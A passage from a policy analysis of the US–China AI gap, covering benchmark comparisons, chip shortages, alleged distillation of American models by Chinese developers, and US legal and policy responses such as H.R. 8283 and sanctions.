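The choice of test probably matters most. CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro shows this best, because on DeepSeek's own selection of benchmarks the same model looked only two months behind. These are some of CAISI's results, in percent:

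| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71 | 46 | 32 |

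V4 Pro is close to Opus 4.6 on the first three tests, which are public and well known, and far behind on the last three. CAISI kept the PortBench questions private, and the version of ARC-AGI-2 it used isn't public either. Distillation could produce this pattern, since student models improve mainly on the kinds of question in their training data. But a developer that never queried an American model could also get it by training on problems similar to those in the well-known tests, or because the test questions ended up in its training data.

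Tests that most models nearly pass also hide differences. On the mathematics test, only three points separate V4 Pro from GPT-5.5. CAISI deals with this by estimating each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, a method that examiners use for students:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ)))

Here p is the chance that a model solves a question, θ is the model's ability and δ is the question's difficulty. Solving a hard question raises the estimate of θ much more than solving an easy one. CAISI rescales this estimate so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so if V4 Pro has a 50 percent chance of solving a question, GPT-5.5 has about a 93 percent chance.

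CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, so it couldn't pick the ones on which V4 Pro did badly. But it weighted its five fields equally, so cybersecurity and abstract puzzles, where the gap is large, make up two-fifths of the total. Someone who cares mainly about ordinary programming could reasonably choose other weights and get a shorter lag. CAISI also belongs to the department that writes the chip controls.

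User ratings make the gap look smallest. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's test of front-end coding (building the part of a website that visitors see). Axios based the headline of *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) on that result. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week later by the British and American government testers, found K3 far behind at hacking. In 41 tests of turning a known software flaw into an attack, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so in 20 on average. On a simulated company network, K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The testers ran only a few benchmarks and called the results preliminary, but the differences are large.

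*US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (Caixin Global, 2026) cites a 2.7 percent gap in scores from Stanford's AI Index. A percentage gap is harder to interpret, because even a small one may take a week or a year to close, depending on how quickly scores on that test are rising.

The gap has probably narrowed somewhat since early 2025, more clearly in some fields than in others, but this is also hard to establish because the measures disagree. On Raschka's measure, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at release in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64, but these are individual flagship models, not an average. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months for 2026 models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's average lag for open models rose from about three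 months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one set of benchmarks for the whole history, because each benchmark belongs to the era in which it was designed.

All these comparisons use publicly available models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, the true gap is wider than any of the figures above.

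### Serving users

The evidence of a chip shortage is clearer when Chinese companies run their models for large numbers of users. After Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-4.7 in December 2025, demand overwhelmed its servers. It capped new sign-ups for its coding product at 20 percent of the earlier daily number, according to an Asia Society essay that argues for stricter controls. A company that turns away customers loses revenue, and its future models may also suffer, since customers' work can be useful training data. DeepSeek regularly reports periods of degraded service, according to the same essay.

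DeepSeek also restricted access to its API after R1 became famous in early 2025. AI Frontiers suggests it did so because it lacked the chips to meet demand. Around the same time, Wang Qi, a senior executive at Tencent's cloud business, suggested that a lack of advanced chips could slow the adoption of AI in China or make it more expensive.

Export controls aren't the only possible cause of such shortages. Demand for AI chips exceeds supply worldwide, and a company whose product suddenly becomes popular may run out of servers in any country. AI Frontiers cites media reports that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips may have been unused in 2025. Shortages could still occur because many of the idle chips were in medium-sized data centres that weren't stable enough to run a large service. State-owned companies had built some of these centres and managed them badly. AI Frontiers suggests, on evidence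 it calls weak, that the controls made the waste worse by convincing officials that any AI chip was worth buying.

The shortage has much more clearly limited China's sales of AI infrastructure abroad. AI Frontiers found only one announced deal for Huawei AI chips outside China by July 2025, for 3,000 chips in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government later retracted it. Chinese companies have partly got around this by publishing their models' weights, which lets foreign users run the models on their own chips. According to the Asia Society essay, Chinese models account for nearly 30 percent of global use of open models. But their developers earn little from most of that use, so it doesn't help them much in paying for more compute.

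### The delays of autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026, American companies made distillation harder and the US government restricted remote access to chips, within about two months of each other. Together, these changes are the closest thing so far to a test of how much Chinese developers depend on distillation and on chips they use remotely.

Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. One of them said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, and that the new chip rule could push the release from the end of the year into early 2027 or later (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

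Moonshot has released a major model about every six months: Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. People familiar with the company told Reuters that it expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. According to 陳 (2026), in *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期*, Kimi K4 would then arrive around mid-2027, and compute inside China couldn't make up for the loss.

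Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents the chips it trains on and prefers foreign suppliers. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3. The Information also reported that Moonshot had cancelled a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia. At the late-November market rate of about $7 an hour for a top Blackwell chip, $150 million would have rented about 2,400 chips for a year, roughly seven times as many as a site can provide to Chinese customers without a licence.

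The timing helps a little to separate the two causes. The chip rule took effect on 19 November, too late to explain why a model due that month wasn't nearly ready. If the source is right, stronger defences against distillation had already delayed Z.ai. Delays from the chip rule were still only forecasts.

This evidence is weak, however. The newspaper and website reports mostly retell the same Reuters story, so they don't confirm one another, and the link between distillation and GLM-5.5's delay rests on one anonymous person. The delay could easily have ordinary engineering causes, since GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion weights, four times as many as the model on which Z.ai built its stopgap, GLM-5.4. An employee might prefer to blame the Americans for a delay of that kind.

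Moonshot's forecast comes from people who should know how it uses its chips, but it assumes that the company loses all its foreign compute. The rule doesn't require that, because data centres can apply for licences, small deployments need none, and sites in the United States aren't covered. Moonshot was also adapting. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had stepped up its efforts to rent capacity in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers, and that Z.ai had partly opened a data centre that runs on Chinese chips.

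Even so, the forecast helps show how much losing compute could matter. Suppose a company's models are three months behind when they come out, and American models improve steadily. If the company releases a model every six months, its newest one is between three and nine months behind, or six on average. If it releases one every twelve months, the average is nine. Doubling the interval would therefore add about three months to the company's average lag, even if each new model was still only three months behind at release. China's overall lag would grow less if other companies released models in between.

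The reports also suggest that distillation was useful enough that losing Claude and GPT as sources hurt the companies, but that they could continue it with other models. A person familiar with Moonshot said the safeguards had slowed its work, and that it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's latest models instead. How long the delay lasts will depend on how well those models work for distillation, and on whether Google and Meta tighten their own defences.

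### What kept the gap small?

A US official told Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling distillation one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In July, Moonshot told Chinese media that Kimi K3's performance came from original improvements to the model's architecture, according to 陳.

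Each side has an obvious interest in the answer, and neither supplied a measurement, so only other evidence about the models could settle the question.

The official's view fits the uneven results of the newest models. Kimi K3 was excellent at building websites and poor at hacking. American companies' safeguards block many requests for help with attacks, so a distiller would find it easier to collect good answers about building websites than about hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* says the cyber results lend support to the distillation allegations. But website code is also a much bigger business than hacking, so Moonshot would have had reason to concentrate on it anyway, and one would expect roughly the same results whether or not it distilled Claude.

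The history of the gap is harder to reconcile with the idea that distillation is the main cause of Chinese progress. R1 was only about four months behind in January 2025, and OpenAI's o1, the American reasoning model it was catching up with, hid its full reasoning from users. OpenAI and DeepSeek disagree about whether R1 learned from o1 anyway. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic counted grew enormously in the summer of 2026, but on Raschka's measure the lag at release was only about two months shorter than R1's. If distillation accounted for most of the progress, such a large increase should probably have closed more of the gap.

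One weakness of that argument is that American companies' spending on compute grew so fast during this time that China might have fallen further behind without distillation. Distillation could therefore have had a large effect even if it only kept the gap from widening. The same is true of every other explanation, since Chinese developers' more efficient designs, their rented foreign chips and research published worldwide may each have offset part of the American advantage in compute.

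Several of these causes also work together. A good engineering team gets more out of a set of Claude's answers than a poor one, and it still needs chips for the reinforcement learning that follows. If losing either distillation or rented chips would delay a model by several months, adding the two delays could count some of the same progress twice. So there may be no single correct figure for the share of China's progress that comes from distillation. It makes more sense to ask how much a given company would slow down if it lost access to American models' answers. The one reported case, GLM-5.5, suggests a delay of weeks or months.

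AI Frontiers concluded in 2025 that the controls had "not seriously slowed" improvements in the quality of Chinese models, because China remained close on the benchmarks. But the controls could still have had a large effect if Chinese companies would otherwise have drawn level or taken the lead. China has not stopped improving or fallen years behind, so the controls have not met the strongest hopes for them. It is also hard to believe that they have had no effect, given how much Chinese companies pay for restricted chips and how Moonshot expects to fare without them.

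### Do the controls help Chinese chipmakers?

Critics say the controls will backfire by speeding up China's chip industry, whatever they do to Chinese AI today. They argue that a shortage of Nvidia chips sends customers and revenue to Huawei and gives Beijing more reason to pay for chip factories. Z.ai's new data centre and Moonshot's plan to approach Chinese chipmakers are early signs of such a shift.

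The Asia Society essay replies that China has been trying to become self-sufficient in chips since 2014, long before the controls on AI chips, and has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the effort. So the controls didn't create the ambition, though they could have strengthened it. The essay makes a better point about results, citing estimates that SMIC, the leading Chinese chipmaker, pays 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC to make chips with a comparable 5-nanometre process and gets about a third as many working ones.

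AI Frontiers considers what would have happened without the restrictions on chipmaking tools. SMIC would have received its first extreme ultraviolet machine from ASML in 2019 and would probably have bought many more. With state support, it could have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. Chinese memory makers would also have had better tools, and Western companies might have invested less, expecting Chinese competition to reduce profits. This scenario is a guess and assumes that SMIC would have used the machines well, but it seems unlikely that being refused them left SMIC better off.

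The critics' argument is stronger for controls on finished chips than for controls on chipmaking tools. Banning sales of Nvidia's chips gives Huawei more customers, but banning sales of the tools makes it harder for Huawei to produce enough chips for them. The extra customers could still help Huawei once it can make more chips, because Chinese programmers are getting used to its software.

The reply would also be much weaker if China learned to make the chipmaking tools itself. CSIS reported that Huawei was said to be testing a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine and aiming for volume production in 2027. It also noted that SMIC made 7-nanometre chips with older machines in 2022, which was well beyond what experts had thought possible.

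## What could law and policy add?

Distilling a leading American model usually breaches the provider's terms of service, but it is less clear whether it also breaks the law. Supporters of tougher rules want the government to act against false accounts, punish the companies behind them, or limit the chips those companies can get. By early December 2026, the administration had promised help and threatened sanctions, but Congress had not passed a law on distillation.

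### Is distillation theft?

The leading American AI companies' terms restrict customers from using a model's answers to build a competing model. A developer that does so has broken a contract, and the provider can close its accounts or sue. But a lawsuit against a Chinese developer might recover little. The provider would have to prove who was behind the accounts opened under false names, and what it had lost even though the developer paid for the answers. It would then have to collect from a company that may own almost nothing in the United States.

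*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that intellectual property law is also a poor fit. Copyright can protect a model's software, which a distiller never sees, but it doesn't protect the model's answers unless a human contributed enough to count as their author. Training on those answers doesn't by itself use anyone's patented method.

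Trade-secret law comes closer, because companies do keep their weights and methods secret. But ordinary answers are hard to call secret, because anyone with an account can get them. The most helpful precedent for providers is *Compulife Software v. Newman*, in which an appeals court allowed a trade-secret claim over the mass copying of online life-insurance quotes. A provider could similarly argue that millions of answers together reveal something no ordinary customer could learn. Sokhansanj thinks the comparison fails because that case involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied software code.

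His argument is weaker for hidden reasoning. He accepted that the case would be different if distillers could obtain full private reasoning, but wrote in July that there was no evidence of this. Anthropic has since accused Moonshot of extracting Claude's reasoning, and in OpenAI's tests, more than half the attempts to extract protected reasoning from GPT-6 Astra succeeded. Federal trade-secret law allows reverse engineering but treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret. A distiller who uses a false account arguably does both. A provider would therefore have a plausible claim over hidden reasoning but a poor one over visible answers.

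The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, is more promising. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who may access certain data don't break this law just by using it for a forbidden purpose. Breaching a provider's terms is therefore not normally enough to break it. But a developer that opens new accounts under false names after the provider has cut it off looks more like an intruder. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of defendants who had entered other people's details on a state website to extract protected records. He concludes that distillers most clearly break the law when they evade access controls, and that "model theft" is the wrong name for the distillation that follows.

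Others focus on the provider's loss when a rival uses fraud to obtain part of the benefit of a model that an American company spent billions of dollars developing. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened in July to sanction Chinese developers that had built their models on "theft". The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a technology policy think tank, argues that the hacking and trade-secret laws are probably not enough against coordinated, industrial-scale extraction. That may justify a new law, but the center also accepts much of what Sokhansanj says about the existing ones.

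American developers are in an awkward position when they object to distillation, because they trained their models on other people's books, articles and art, often without permission. Authors and media companies are still suing them, and the developers generally argue that this training is fair use. If courts accept that argument for novels, which copyright protects, it will be hard to explain why training on a chatbot's mostly unprotected answers is worse. American developers also distill one another's models. Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent.

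None of this excuses the use of false accounts. Fedasiuk would sanction such fraud on an industrial scale but not distillation itself, because a ban on distillation would be unenforceable and would protect two or three companies from competition. The charge of hypocrisy also has little bearing on national security, because a government may want to keep a capability from a rival's army whether or not the company that developed it treated authors fairly.

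### Collecting answers and using them

Rules on accounts and resellers can make answers more expensive to collect, but they do nothing about answers that a developer has already saved. Limits on chips, customers and finance can still affect a developer that finished collecting months ago. The main proposals differ in which of these they do:

| Proposal | Legal basis | Status in early December 2026 | Main effect |
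|---|---|---|---|
| White House memorandum | Presidential authority over agencies | In effect since 23 April | Makes collecting harder |
| H.R. 8283 | New law | Approved in committee only | Deters collecting; sanctions could limit use |
| Entity List | Existing export control law | No listing over distillation by mid-October | Limits use |
| Customer-identity duties | New law or rule | No general duty for API providers | Makes collecting harder |
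| Antitrust clearance | Agency guidance or new law | Proposed | Makes collecting harder |
| Holding models back | Mostly voluntary | Some companies do it | Delays collecting |
| Tighter chip sales | Existing law and the defence bill | Some rules in force; House vote pending | Limits use |

### The April memorandum

On 23 April 2026 the White House science office sent federal agencies NSTM-4, a memorandum on distillation. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) lists its four commitments. The government would tell American AI companies about distillers' tactics and identities, help the companies coordinate, develop good defensive practices with them, and explore ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. According to the memorandum, distilled models don't fully reproduce the originals but can perform comparably on selected benchmarks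 at lower cost.

It imposed no duties on companies or penalties on distillers. The next day the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In June President Trump ordered the military and intelligence agencies to help protect frontier models from distillation, as The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports. The NSA, CISA and FBI issued their advisory in September.

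The memorandum probably helps most with attribution. A provider knows its own traffic better than the government does, but intelligence agencies may be able to find out who controls a reseller in Singapore. The promise of accountability had led to little beyond threats by mid-October, when *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that the US government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation.

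### H.R. 8283

The main bill on distillation is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 0 a week later. In the version Huizenga introduced, a "model extraction attack" means extracting the capabilities of a closed American model without authorisation, in order to train or improve another model, in any of these ways:

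- by getting round access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- by using fraudulent or unauthorised credentials; or
- by breaching terms that specifically prohibit training on the model's output.

Officials could infer the queries' purpose from their volume, pattern and timing, or from the use of coordinated accounts. Within 180 days, the State Department would have to identify the attackers and the foreign resellers that supply them with accounts. It would publish a list of attackers, and the President could freeze the assets of attackers and resellers. A committee of agencies would vote on whether to add offenders to the Entity List.

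Read literally, the bill limits that vote to attacks that take place after State finishes its assessment, and requires the vote within 210 days of the bill becoming law. If the assessment took the full 180 days, the committee would have at most 30 days of new conduct to consider. The vote would not cover the campaigns that prompted the bill, although the President could still freeze assets because of them.

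The third way of meeting the definition has drawn the most criticism. Suppose a Canadian student pays for Claude under her own name, collects 1,000 answers and trains a small open model on them, against Anthropic's terms. This is a model extraction attack, and the bill makes a foreigner from any country who commits one an "entity of concern". An American student could do the same without facing the bill's sanctions. The government would be very unlikely to sanction the Canadian, but her university's lawyers might tell her to stop.

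Nathan Lambert makes a broader version of this objection and warns that sweeping bans would harm open research, much of which relies on stronger models to produce training data. The bill's supporters can reply that it protects only closed models and exempts training the owner permits, but an owner has little reason to permit training that helps a competitor. The terms are private contracts that differ between companies and can change often. 蕃新聞, a Taiwanese news site, describes a narrower definition that would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. This would spare the student and still cover the campaigns Anthropic described in February. The same article reports a proposal to publish a summary of the evidence against each company on the list, so that the government doesn't simply repeat what AI companies tell it.

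The bill's assessment could be useful even if no sanctions followed. Just Security hopes it would show how much particular Chinese companies rely on distillation. Sokhansanj also wants an official study, preferably by CAISI, before Congress adopts anything stronger. He doubts that distillation matters much to the best developers, because DeepSeek had made only 150,000 exchanges with Claude by February and was still among China's strongest. Anthropic later counted 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks, which weakens that example. An assessment couldn't settle the question without the Chinese companies' training records.

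H.R. 8283 had not become law by 15 November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass it. Just Security had thought it might be added to the annual defence bill. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) lists three chip measures in the House version of that bill but not H.R. 8283, so the negotiators probably left it out. If H.R. 8283 doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

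### Other bills

A second bipartisan bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026) notes in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that the institute would first have to define a distillation attack. The standards would help smaller providers most, since Anthropic and OpenAI already have their own defences.

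One of its sponsors, Pat Harrigan, told Johnson that rivals can stay six to twelve months behind the United States for 5 to 10 percent of the spending. That would be a ten- to twentyfold saving, while Epoch AI estimated only a severalfold saving in compute. Chinese companies also save money through lower wages and more efficient designs, so Harrigan probably attributes too much of the saving to distillation.

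Two procurement proposals would reduce the market for Chinese models, whether or not they were distilled. The China FIREWALL Act would bar federal agencies from buying them or software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would stop the Pentagon from using models from ten Chinese companies, or models substantially derived from those models, including by distillation. A broad reading could exclude Nvidia's latest Nemotron models, which Nvidia distilled in large part from Chinese ones. Both measures were still proposals when Zhou described them in October.

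### The Entity List and sanctions

The Entity List names foreign companies and other parties that can't receive goods, software or technology covered by the EAR without a licence, which BIS usually refuses. Commerce and the other agencies involved can already add a company that acts against American national security or foreign policy interests, so they don't need H.R. 8283 to list distillers. IAPS and Just Security favour doing so.

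Z.ai's experience suggests that listing alone would do little to stop them. Commerce put the company on the list in January 2025 over its alleged role in China's military modernisation. Z.ai has since released some of the best open-weight models, and in September 2026 the three agencies accused it of distilling American ones. A listing adds little to the chip controls, because advanced chips for China already need a licence. It also doesn't clearly cover access to a model. In practice, it would mainly close off licences that BIS might otherwise grant, such as those for H200s, and make foreign suppliers more cautious.

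Financial sanctions would hurt a company more. The President could use the emergency-powers statute to freeze its American assets and bar Americans from doing business with it. Just Security warns that this would disrupt payments and hosting, and would raise hard questions for American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. It recommends exemptions and time to wind down existing contracts. But sanctions couldn't delete copies of a model's weights that people had already downloaded.

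IAPS also suggests using the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which provides for sanctions on foreigners who steal trade secrets. The government would have to show that distillation is trade-secret theft. Sokhansanj fears that stretching the definition to cover it would eventually affect lawsuits between American companies.

In July, China's Commerce Ministry threatened to retaliate with "all necessary measures" if the United States substantially harmed Chinese interests, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). The ministry accused Washington of a double standard, saying many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The comparison is weak where the Chinese models are open-weight and their licences allow distillation, because companies can use them without false accounts.

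Just Security describes the threat of sanctions as leverage. If the President can choose whether to impose them, a Chinese company has a reason to stop distilling and offer commitments that Washington can verify. But verification would be difficult, because a fall in suspicious traffic could mean the company had stopped or had found a better reseller.

### Identity checks and shared warnings

Congress could require companies that sell access to models or cloud computing to verify their customers' identities, as banks must. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 sought similar checks, according to *DeepSeek, Distillation, and AI IP Theft*, an explainer from the Washington advocacy group ARI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and nothing comparable seems to have replaced it for companies that sell access to models. The November 2026 rule on remote access requires data centres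 to check who owns their large customers, but it covers access to computing power, not to models' answers.

A legal duty would prevent distillers from moving to the provider with the weakest checks, and it could also cover American aggregators. Transfer stations outside the United States would be harder to reach, and they could pay real people to pass the checks. If renting a verified identity cost $50, replacing the 24,000 accounts that Anthropic reported in February would cost $1.2 million. That is a quarter of the higher estimate of what the answers cost, so a serious developer could afford it.

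The duty would work better if providers could warn one another about the same network of accounts. According to an article in Just Security, antitrust law probably allows them to share narrow technical information, but each exchange needs its own legal analysis, and cautious company lawyers slow it down. The Law Reform Institute, the article author's organisation, has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for a joint statement like the one they issued on cybersecurity in 2014. Congress put that policy into law in 2015 with an antitrust exemption, and could do the same for sharing information about distillation.

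This is one of the least demanding proposals, and people who disagree about much else support it. Sokhansanj, who rejects calling such copying theft, also wants a targeted safe harbour. The protection would need limits, because companies allowed to exchange lists of suspicious customers could also use them to keep out competitors. No joint statement seems to have followed by December.

### Holding models back

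A company can prevent outsiders from distilling a new model by not selling access to it. The government has mostly left this decision to developers. In June 2026 President Trump's Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary process for assessing frontier models and ruled out mandatory licensing before release, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). Ten days later, Commerce's letter to Anthropic showed that the department was willing to restrict a model after release.

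Delaying a model's release has limited benefit for American developers. Suppose a company normally uses a new model privately for two months before releasing it, and a Chinese developer needs six weeks to distill it. If the company waits five months instead, the American product and the Chinese model both reach customers three months later, still six weeks apart. The company gains three more months in which only its own staff can use the model for research, but it loses three months of sales. Customers who can't wait may turn to an open-weight Chinese model.

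Selective release forgoes less of a model's benefit when a few customers account for most of it, as with defensive cybersecurity. It is much harder to justify for a general coding model, because millions of paying programmers want the same abilities that distillers do.

### Chip controls as an answer to distillation

*US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used distillation to argue for tighter chip controls. FDD Action (2026), which lobbies for tougher policies on China, calls distillation a loophole in those controls and supports H.R. 8283 as a way to close it. The two proposals can work together, because H.R. 8283 would make answers riskier to collect and chip limits would leave a developer less compute to make use of them. The defence bill's chip measures are therefore relevant to distillation even though they don't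 mention it.

Chatham House doubts that chip controls alone can achieve their aim. It argues that smugglers will keep finding routes, that better algorithms reduce the need for chips, and that countries also compete on how widely they use AI. Supporters of the controls can answer that wide use also requires many chips. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources, and it wants to keep them as one of several layers.

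The other layers Chatham House suggests are checks on who uses frontier models through the cloud and limits on what they can ask and how often. Getting round all the layers would be harder than getting round any one of them, but the limits would also apply to honest customers. Chatham House also warns that the layers will have gaps if each country writes its own rules.
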